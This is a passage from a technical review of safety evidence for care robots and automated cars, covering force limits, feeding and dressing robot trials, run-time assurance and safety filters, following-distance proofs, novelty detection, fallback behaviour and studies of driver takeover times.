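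The pressure figures are unsettled even for healthy adults. An earlier study, the source of some of the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, put the 90th percentile for the abdomen at 335 N/cm². Behrens and colleagues used a block of the same shape on a control group of 11 people and got 49 N/cm². Volunteers in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also began to feel pain below the specification's limits. Staying just within the published limits is therefore weak evidence that a robot will not cause a factory worker pain, and weaker evidence that it will not harm a patient.

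Once a developer has chosen a limit, the worst moment of a trial matters more than the average. Pagliarani and colleagues express the safety margin at time t as

ρ(t) = 1 − F(t)/F_max

where F is the contact force and F_max the limit for that person and body part. Suppose a dressing robot pulls on a forearm with 20 N for a minute, apart from one brief jerk of 110 N. With a limit of 100 N, the margin is 0.8 for nearly the whole minute, but it drops to −0.1 during the jerk, and the robot should fail the trial. Such moments are also what learned controllers have seen least of. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, report that detailed data on failed and nearly failed contacts are scarce.

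### Hazards in a robot that supports patients

A robot can stay within every force limit and still hurt someone by moving at the wrong moment. Stefanakos and colleagues looked for such hazards in MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with little upper-body strength during a mammogram. Radiographers cannot hold these patients in position because of the X-rays. Heat-sensing cameras estimate the patient's posture, and force sensors in the robot's wrists help it adjust its support. The developers have tried it on a 50 kg mannequin and a member of their team.

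The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries to chart the actions and checks in the whole session. They then applied two methods to the chart. In the first, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), analysts consider what would happen if each step did not occur, occurred without cause, came too early or too late, or used a wrong value. For the step "move the arms", a wrong value could be an angle in the wrong units.

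The second method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. It looks for dangerous interactions between parts that all work correctly. The team used it to study the people in the room and listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients. For example, a radiographer might accept the posture reading before the patient has settled, or a patient might move away before the arms are clear. The team also listed seven general errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading a status display or trusting the automation too much.

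Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. The team generally rated acting too early as more dangerous than acting too late. They rated seven of the 12 early cases as high hazards, including arms that move before the patient is ready, and ten of the 14 late cases as mere annoyances. The two late cases rated as high hazards were a delay in detecting a fault and a delay in obeying a request to stop. MammoBot should therefore generally wait when in doubt, but it should always stop promptly.

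The developers rewrote their requirements accordingly. The patient's posture must stay stable for a minimum time before the arms help with positioning, a single action by one person must not be enough to start a dangerous step, and the system must check everything again after an interruption. They also added a requirement that the arms go into a loose, low-force position after a fault, which is harder to get right. Loosening the arms helps a patient they are squeezing, but the same analysis rates withdrawing support from a patient who still depends on it as a high hazard.

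Stefanakos and colleagues describe their results as a starting point for testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe. The severity ratings are expert judgements about a planned procedure, and real patients may do things that nobody in the workshops imagined. Patients will also have little chance to get used to the robot, since each would encounter it only about once every three years.

### Feeding people outside the laboratory

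Feeding robots have also been tested in people's homes. Lead researcher Amal Nanavati explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that laboratory studies of feeding usually test one part of the task and control everything else about the meal. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues instead tested whole meals in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. They developed the robot with two community researchers, both paralysed by spinal cord injuries.

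The robot is an arm, mounted on a wheelchair or table, that spears bite-sized food with a fork. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image, a learned model outlines it, and a second learned component chooses one of seven ways to spear it. The second component is designed to keep learning, but what it learns affects only how the robot picks up food, not how it approaches the face. Near the face, the arm stops if it meets more than 1 N of force. This is far below the limits for blunt contact, but a fork is pointed, and even a small force could injure an eye.

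In the first study, five participants and one of the community researchers each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. All six normally needed a carer's help to eat. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). After picking up a bite, the robot stopped where the user could eat it 94% of the time for one participant and every time for the others. A bite took between one and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

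Every meal departed from the plan in some way. Users handled 47 of these departures themselves through the app on their phone or tablet, 22 of them during a single meal when full-screen pop-ups kept getting in the way. Researchers had to step in 24 times, an average of four times per meal. They intervened physically 15 times, for example by moving the plate or straightening the fork, and through the software nine times. The paper counts these interventions but not injuries or near misses, so it is better evidence of how often the robot needs help than of how often it could hurt someone.

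In the second study, one of the community researchers, Jonathan Ko, ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. The team had listed 15 things that could go wrong, such as a cough, a dropped bite or a failed network, but they met problems in Ko's home that they had not anticipated. Reflections on Ko's forehead made the software detect faces that were not there, so a carer put a cap on him. In some light, face detection became so unreliable that he did not want the fork to approach by itself, because it might come near his eyes. Damage in transit had also shifted the camera slightly, enough for the fork to strike food off-centre and send it rolling away.

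Ko could pause the robot at any time and steer it himself. He worked out a resting position from which turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so he could feed himself with one button and without face detection. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites on its own. In the other four, he made up for its failures by combining automatic movements with his own steering.

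This is good evidence that an alert user with enough control can cope with events the developers did not foresee, which is close to the platform's second condition. But Ko is a co-author who had worked on the system with the team. A resident with dementia could not be expected to diagnose a false face detection or invent a new resting position, so the robot would have to handle the problem itself or a carer would have to be nearby.

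The means of control can also fail when someone needs it. Participants who operated the app by voice or with a mouth joystick could not do so while chewing or talking. The system has a separate emergency stop button within the user's reach. The MammoBot analysis recommends several independent ways to stop the robot because the robot may not recognise a spoken "stop".

*WAFFLE* (2025) describes a robot that uses wearable sensors to predict when a person is ready for the next bite. In an earlier phase, participants accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths while the fork was still on its way. The researchers changed the set-up before testing it at home with two people with motor impairments. One chose the least assertive setting and the other the most assertive, so a single fixed timing would have suited one of them badly.

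The home test used FEAST, a feeding system that lets users change the robot's behaviour in ordinary language. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that a large language model turns a spoken or written request into a structured change to the robot's program, and that two community researchers tried the system at home for five days. Personal settings help with differences like those in *WAFFLE*, but they also give each user a slightly different robot from the one the developers tested. Developers then have to test the range of permitted changes as well as the original program.

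### Dressing someone who moves

Dressing involves longer contact than feeding, and the sleeve hides part of the arm from the camera. Most earlier dressing robots required the person to keep the arm still. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) let people move once the arm was in the sleeve. Their robot learned from experts' demonstrations on motionless arms. During dressing, it tracks the uncovered part of the arm and shifts its planned path to follow, limiting each correction to prevent sudden movements.

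The trial of the robot dressing method involved nine participants, three types of garment and six patterns of arm movement. The method outperformed the comparison methods on dressing progress, freedom of movement and comfort. This supports the claim that a robot trained on still arms can adapt to moving ones. The trial is weaker evidence about how the robot handles snags, because the method relies on vision and does not use force feedback. If a thumb catches in the lining, the camera may show an arm in the right place while the pull on the thumb increases.

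The dressing robot in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) combines a camera with force sensors in its arm. Its developers tested it on participants who made seven large arm movements, meant to represent problems such as tremor, muscle spasms or a change of posture. Four of the movements and both garments were absent from the data used to fine-tune the robot, so this was a fairer test of new situations than repeating the training examples. Participants then rated whether the robot handled their movements well and used an appropriate amount of force.

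Still, movements that researchers choose in advance do not test the robot in situations they failed to anticipate, even if the movements are new to the robot. A real spasm may be faster or stronger than the imitation and may come when the sleeve is tightest. Comfort ratings are useful, but they cannot replace force measurements for people who have little feeling in the arm or cannot say that something hurts.

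### Who takes part and who stands by

Developers often begin with healthy volunteers because someone who can push the robot away runs less risk from a prototype, and such a trial can reveal basic faults. For example, *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2026) reports a first test of a new utensil with 12 university participants without disabilities. They steered the robot with a joystick, which many people who need such a utensil could not easily do. The test can show that the utensil holds cereal, but not how well the robot feeds someone with a stiff neck, a weak swallow or sudden spasms.

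Trials are more informative when they go on to include the intended users. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), researchers tested their robot with nine able-bodied people, then with eight people whose disabilities made it hard to feed themselves, and finally with a man with quadriplegia at home. They concluded that the system was safe and easy to use. Eight people are too few for a general claim of safety, because a robot that harmed 31% of its users would still have a 5% chance of harming none of the eight.

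Total hours of use are also low. Nanavati and colleagues report more than 15 hours of feeding across their studies. By the exposure formula for failure-free use, 15 hours without a serious injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that such injuries happen less than once every five hours, which is an unacceptable rate for a feeding robot. The hours also came from only six people, one of whom ate most of the meals, so they are weak evidence of how well the robot would work for others.

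Helpers make these trials safer, but they also make the results harder to interpret. An occupational therapist supervised the sessions in *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), in which residents of a care facility used a feeding robot with pre-programmed movements. During the campus meals studied by Nanavati and colleagues, one researcher monitored the software and could shut it down. If a helper moves a plate before the fork hits its rim, the log records an intervention, but nobody learns what the robot would have done. Interventions can range from restarting a frozen app to pulling a fork away from an eye, so developers could learn more from such trials by recording what each one probably prevented.

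Having helpers present also changes how people behave. Ko said that without the researchers he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. A robot left waiting beside someone for half an hour faces situations that don't arise during a supervised meal, such as a visitor moving the table or the user falling asleep. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that researchers should eventually be absent, though this would remove the main protection when a robot has little experience.

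Results from feeding and dressing do not carry over to bathing or lifting. Bathing involves wet skin and contact with far more of the body, including places for which Behrens and colleagues measured no limit. A lifting robot holding someone above the floor cannot back away when its confidence is low, as a feeding robot usually can. Dropping the person, its most serious failure, may also be too rare to appear in a trial of a few people.

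## Proofs, run-time monitors and safe fallback behaviour

A small trial will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 lifts, but developers can still limit the harm it does. If a mechanical brake keeps a robot's arm from descending faster than 10 centimetres a second, a wrong command, a power cut or a visitor leaning on the arm cannot make it drop a patient. The engineers don't have to foresee these causes, because the brake acts on the movement itself.

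Most limits have to vary with the surroundings. A car can safely do 100 km/h on an empty motorway but not ten metres behind a lorry, so software has to continually work out what is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system reacted to the aircraft's path, so its designers did not need to list every reason why a pilot might dive.

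### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes commands, and a separate safety mechanism blocks any that would lead to danger. In one version, called Simplex, a run-time monitor switches control to a simple backup controller when necessary. Rueß and Burton explain that engineers can develop the monitor and the switch using traditional safety methods, which takes the learned component off the safety-critical path.

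The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour is two feet from a wall and has not yet hit it, but no brake can stop it in time. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller set of safe states, from which the backup controller can always keep the machine inside that set. For the car, these are the combinations of speed and distance at which braking can still prevent a collision.

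The proof proceeds one step at a time. The machine starts in a safe state, and the monitor approves a learned command only if the next state is safe too. Otherwise the backup takes over, and the engineers have already shown that its command leads to a safe state. The machine therefore always stays in a safe state.

This argument depends on a correct monitor, an accurate model of the machine and working brakes, but not on any assumption about the neural network. A developer can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, whereas a safety claim based on test mileage would need new evidence. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller and regard run-time assurance as an addition to it.

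*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests Simplex on path-following mobile robots. The robots stayed safe both when the researchers injected faults and when the primary controller was a network trained by imitation. Choosing between controllers took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The main drawback is lost performance. If engineers can prove safety only for a small set of states, the backup will often interrupt a learned controller that is doing nothing dangerous.

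Some companies use a learned checker instead. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate AI-based system in each of its robotaxis checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This checker may catch many mistakes, but the step-by-step proof does not cover it unless somebody can show that it never approves an unsafe path. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end models introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the same argument is the reason for having an independent check.

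### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that a monitor can enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS formalises five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. According to Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the aim is to prove mathematically that complying with the rules prevents collisions.

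The rule against hitting the car in front sets a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

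Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car can travel up to 15.25 metres while responding, reaching 31 m/s, and another 120.1 metres while braking. The front car travels at least 56.3 metres before it stops. The minimum gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

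When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that this response keeps the rear car behind the front one. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small, so the rear car never hits the front one, whatever the reason the driver ahead brakes.

The guarantee no longer holds if the front car stops faster than B allows. This table shows what happens if the rear car keeps a 79-metre gap and the other assumptions hold at their worst values.

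| How the front car stops | Distance it covers | Gap the rear car needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 56 m | 79 m | The rear car just stops in time |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 90 m | Collision at about 34 km/h |
| Hits an obstacle and stops at once | 0 m | 135 m | Collision at about 76 km/h |

A crash is not certain even in the last case, but the proof no longer rules one out. If the rear car can in fact brake at 8 m/s², it stops with almost 4 metres to spare.

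Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A developer could assume that the front car can stop instantly, but every car would then have to treat the one ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. The researchers want regulators to settle on reasonable values. The remaining risk therefore depends partly on a policy decision about B, which mathematical proof cannot settle.

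*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which came from a project that Intel supported, examines these assumptions. Worn brakes, a puddle or a steep hill can reduce the rear car's braking below the assumed value b, and ice has the largest effect. At 25 m/s, two cars with excellent grip need a gap of 49 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the worst case requires 727 metres, and a car that always kept that gap would be useless.

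They also found a case outside the original analysis, which assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 6, the formula gives a gap of about 0.3 metres, because it compares only the places where the cars come to rest. But the rear car is still faster when it starts to brake, and it gains about 5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car. The original proof is sound, but a developer who applied the formula to a rear car with better brakes would get a dangerously short gap.

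To avoid using the worst case everywhere, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry level road and icy slopes, each with its own proven distance. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which part it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) similarly ties the braking term to the reported road surface and adds a margin that grows as speed rises and visibility worsens. If the software reports a dry road when there is ice, either method can give a gap that is far too short.

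### Limiting how fast a robot hand approaches a face

A similar limit can apply to the speed of a robot that works close to a person's body. A control barrier function, h, is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition that h must never fall faster than α·h, where α is a positive constant. The speed at which the robot may approach the boundary therefore decreases as it gets closer, reaching zero at the boundary.

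For a robot hand at distance d from someone's face, let h = d − d_min, where d_min is the closest distance allowed. If the face is still and the hand approaches at speed v, then h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With d_min at 5 centimetres and α at 2 per second, the speed limit is 100 centimetres per second at a distance of 55 centimetres, 40 at 25 centimetres, 10 at 10 centimetres, and zero at 5 centimetres. Even if the learned controller always commands full speed, the hand slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the boundary.

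Software enforces the limit with a filter, which replaces each unsafe command with the nearest command that satisfies the condition and leaves safe commands unchanged. Unlike a Simplex switch, the filter can correct a command slightly without taking over completely. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can make a machine chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

The simple limit fails if the person moves. If the face approaches at speed w, the condition becomes v + w ≤ α(d − d_min). When someone 10 centimetres away leans forward at 30 centimetres per second, the hand must retreat at 20 centimetres per second or faster. It can do so only if the camera measures the movement quickly and the arm has room behind it. For someone with sudden spasms, engineers would have to assume a maximum value for w, which is as debatable as assuming how hard a car ahead can brake.

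The guarantee also depends on whether the motors can slow the hand quickly enough. A hand moving at 1 metre per second has to slow down at 2 m/s² to keep within the example limit. If its motors can manage only 1 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition. To check for such conflicts, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests for when a filter is guaranteed to have a valid command. For this robot, halving α would also halve the top speed at that distance and reduce the required deceleration to 0.5 m/s².

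A filter may also stop a robot from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses undesired equilibria, places where a filtered machine comes to rest short of its goal. A robot hand reaching for a cup on the far side of someone's head could get stuck in front of the face, because its controller keeps commanding it to move straight ahead and the filter keeps blocking that motion.

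Feeding is harder still, because the fork has to cross the boundary. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) deals with a similar problem for robots that pick up objects among obstacles. Its filter uses the learned model's internal attention to identify the robot's target, and stops treating that object as an obstacle. So the protection depends on the model it is supposed to guard. If the filter picks the wrong object, it removes the limit for something the robot should avoid.

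Contact raises concerns besides speed. Zhang and colleagues report that a single barrier function often stops being valid when a robot goes from moving freely to sticking or sliding, because the laws governing its movement change abruptly. A dressing robot would need different barrier functions for reaching towards an arm and for pulling a sleeve along it, as well as contact limits suited to the patient.

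### Detecting unfamiliar input

The following-distance rule and the speed limit depend on sensor readings. Developers can add a monitor meant to detect inputs that the learned component has not learned to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples of such inputs for a traffic-sign detector designed for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training set.

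Some monitors measure how much a new image differs from the training images. Others give the same image to several separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Comparing new images with the training images works best when the whole scene has changed, such as when a model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. It is less likely to help with a sign that the model saw in training but failed to learn, because nothing about the image is new. It could also miss the oxygen tube in the nursing home, because almost all of the camera image would still look like ordinary floor.

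False alarms cause more trouble than their rate suggests because truly novel situations are rare. A monitor might detect 95% of novel inputs and raise a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. If one decision in 100,000 involves a novel input, the expected results are as follows.

| Per 100,000 decisions | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Familiar | About 1,000 | About 99,000 |

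At ten decisions a second, the machine would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average and encounter something novel about once every three hours, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous, and a driver or carer who had to respond to each one would soon stop paying attention.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Developers can lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more novel inputs. They can also require three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to one in a million decisions. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next two. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels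 6 metres.

A better solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A vehicle that slightly increases its following distance does little harm if the alarm is false. A lifting robot can pause before it takes a person's weight, when waiting is still harmless, and keep stronger responses for alarms that a second sensor confirms.

The detection rate is also harder to establish than the false-alarm rate. Developers can measure false alarms on recordings of ordinary use, but to measure detection they need novel inputs, which they have to think of and collect. A monitor that detects 95% of foreign road signs may not detect 95% of objects that fall off lorries. A measured detection rate is therefore weaker evidence about situations nobody foresaw than about the kinds of novelty that testers tried.

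*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using tests to set a monitor's alarm thresholds and identify which failures it should detect. Hodge and colleagues add that developers must decide in advance how the system will respond to an alarm and how they will correct the underlying problem.

### When stopping is not safe

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safer to do. In cars up to automation level 3, the fallback may be a human who takes over, if that person can do so in time. Without such a person, the obvious fallback is to stop. Many machines can stop safely at almost any moment, but cars in traffic and robots holding people often cannot.

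A car that halts in a live motorway lane becomes an obstacle. In the earlier example, a car 79 metres behind another had enough room to stop, but the same car needs 135 metres to stop for one that is already stationary. If the halted car is just beyond a bend, the next driver may not see it from that distance. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer but demands more of the car. Slowing from 30 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, during which the car still needs power, steering and enough working sensors to find a clear space.

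The best fallback depends on what has failed. A car with one blocked camera might still reach the next exit, while one that has lost most of its sensors might have to brake in its lane with its hazard lights on. Engineers need to test each manoeuvre with the relevant parts disabled, because a fallback that needs the broken sensor will fail too.

If a robotic patient lift stops halfway, it leaves a person hanging in a sling, perhaps in pain or short of breath. Brakes that clamp shut when the power fails prevent a fall but don't get the person down, so the robot also needs a backup battery or a handle with which a carer can lower them slowly. Lowering is also risky, because someone may have moved the bed or be standing underneath. The lift could reduce these risks by checking its battery, straps and landing place before it raises anyone, when not starting is still safe.

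A robot that balances on two legs must constantly adjust itself even to stand still. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) note that locking the joints and cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe but may make a humanoid fall over. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. Its weight alone exerts a force of about 650 newtons, whereas Behrens and colleagues proposed a pinching limit of 140 newtons for the thigh muscle. Prather and Keller warn that a falling robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person.

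A humanoid can try to avoid falling by taking a step, crouching or swinging its arms, but each of these movements might hit someone nearby. Many safety standards require that stopping a machine create no new hazard, but a balancing robot may be unable to meet this requirement. Standards also usually express a safety function's dependability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Prather and Keller consider this a poor fit for balance, because success depends on what the robot is doing and what is happening around it. A robot could recover from a push on a dry floor and fall after the same push on a wet one, even with every part working. Prather and Keller found no published standard test of how well a humanoid keeps its balance.

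ISO is drafting a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that publication was planned for about May 2028.

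The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a nursing home. For robots outside industry, ISO refers to other standards, such as the one for personal care robots. That standard requires makers to minimise the risk of overturning, but according to Prather and Keller it relies on stability tests for wheelchairs and does not address machines that balance themselves. The makers of a humanoid that helps people out of bed would therefore have to find their own way to show that its fallback is safe.

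### What the guarantees depend on

The case for formal guarantees is that a proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, not only those that testers tried. Test driving would also take too long to show that a self-driving car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that such cars cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving.

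Critics reply that such a proof leaves out perception, which is the hardest part. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that a car cannot be guaranteed to obey the rule against hitting the vehicle in front if its sensors fail to detect that vehicle. The software then calculates no distance at all, because it has no vehicle to apply the formula to. The proof also assumes limits on how people behave, and a driver or patient may exceed them.

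One reply is to use several independent sensing systems. If each of two systems misses something dangerous in one hour out of 30,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss something in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check the sensing. But the errors may not be independent. Heavy snow can impair a camera and a laser scanner together, and two networks trained on similar pictures may overlook the same wheelchair user.

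In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reply more directly by giving the monitor a much simpler form of perception. Their safety layer uses laser measurements to detect that something is there, without identifying it. A geometric analysis guarantees detection of any obstacle at distance x whose height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 10 centimetres, the layer is guaranteed to detect a box 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away. A car that responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 65 km/h, so that is its maximum safe speed.

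The researchers tested the idea in a simulator with a learned driving system. They made the system blind to a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, and ran each set-up ten times per scenario.

| Set-up | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
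| With the new safety layer | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The earlier layer often stopped for obstacles that were not in the way. The new one takes the lane markings from the learned system and only eases off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer may use such information if it comes from a part of the system independent of obstacle detection. It may not use anything that the learned obstacle detector also relies on, because a single fault could then disable both detectors.

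The improved layer can be less safe than the earlier one if the learned system both misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane markings. The earlier layer brakes for obstacles in any lane, while the new one might place an obstacle straight ahead in the next lane and not brake. Bansal and colleagues exclude this double failure from the guarantees of both designs.

These results are good evidence that a proof can cover some failures of learned perception. The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child running into the road. It also applies only to obstacles above a minimum height. With the same illustrative values, an oxygen tube on a nursing-home floor is too low for guaranteed detection at any distance.

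Every driver relies on assumptions about others. RSS also partly answers the objection about people, because it expresses these assumptions as numbers that a regulator can set and engineers can compare with traffic records. If records show cars braking harder than 8 m/s² on dry roads, the regulator can raise the limit and accept longer gaps. Comparable figures are harder to collect for nursing home residents, whose strength and movements vary from person to person and sometimes from day to day.

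Care robots can use safety limits that need little or no perception, such as a weak motor or a mechanical stop. But these limits reduce what a robot can do, since an arm too weak to hurt anyone cannot lift a patient. The more strength a task requires, the more its safety depends on sensors and on assumptions about the person.

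## Experiments on whether people can take back control

When a run-time monitor misses a danger, the last safeguard is often a person with a brake pedal or a stop button. The platform's second condition, that people control the system or can safely regain control, depends on that person. To take over from a car, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do, and steer or brake. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres for every second this takes.

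### How long drivers need after a warning

A level 3 car asks its driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues analysed 520 cases in 2019 and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

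The review also lists results from experiments by Körber, Li, Yoon and their colleagues. Each pair of rows below comes from one experiment.

| Situation | Average takeover time (standard deviation) | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 77 m |
| Younger drivers, heavy traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) | 106 m |
| Younger drivers who were reading | 3.61 s (1.79) | 108 m |
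| Older drivers who were reading | 4.33 s (1.84) | 130 m |
| Watching a video, visual alert | 2.42 s (1.09) | 73 m |
| Watching a video, visual alert and vibration | 1.88 s (0.80) | 56 m |

Heavy traffic added almost a second to the time drivers took to take back control. Studies in the review found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, so drivers probably spent most of the extra time understanding the traffic and choosing a response. A simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), suggests one reason. Participants looked at the speedometer and central mirror less often while the car drove itself than during handovers and takeovers, so they were gathering information when they already needed to use it.

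An older driver who is reading and is one standard deviation slower than average would need about 6.2 seconds, or 185 metres, to take back control. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of people who take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will put some drivers in danger.

Warning drivers much earlier doesn't solve the problem, because they may mistake a very early request to take control for a false alarm and ignore it. The review suggests predicting how much time each driver will need and adding a margin. That would help only if the predictions were also accurate for drivers who are slow to take control.

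### Failures without a warning

If a level 2 system makes a mistake without detecting it, the driver gets no request to take over. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested drivers in this situation for *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* Those with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and all of them acted before the car drifted out of its lane. Those with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. Moving a hand to the wheel takes far less than the extra 4.8 seconds, so the hands-off drivers probably also noticed the failure later.

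Alambeigi and McDonald (2021) found that how critical the situation was affected takeovers more than the lack of an alert did. In critical situations, however, failures without an alert seemed to lead to unsafe manoeuvres.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examines 6,206 that happened during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

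That sounds alarming, but it can happen even when a driver brakes well. If the rear car slows at b relative to the car in front, the time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

dTTC/dt = −1 + s·b/c²

The time to collision therefore rises only once b exceeds c²/s. For example, suppose the gap s is 30 metres, the closing speed c is 10 m/s and the deceleration b is 2 m/s². The cars stop closing after five seconds, when they are 5 metres apart, but the time to collision first falls from 3 seconds to about 2.2. The driver avoids the crash but has little margin for another problem. The recordings also leave out drivers who never intervened, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people miss a failure.

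Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, of which 323 involved rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings do not show which component was responsible.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

The American motoring organisation AAA tested driver assistance in heavy traffic. Its *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports a notable event every 9.1 minutes on average, most often because the system responded poorly to a vehicle cutting in. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events, or about once every 11 minutes.

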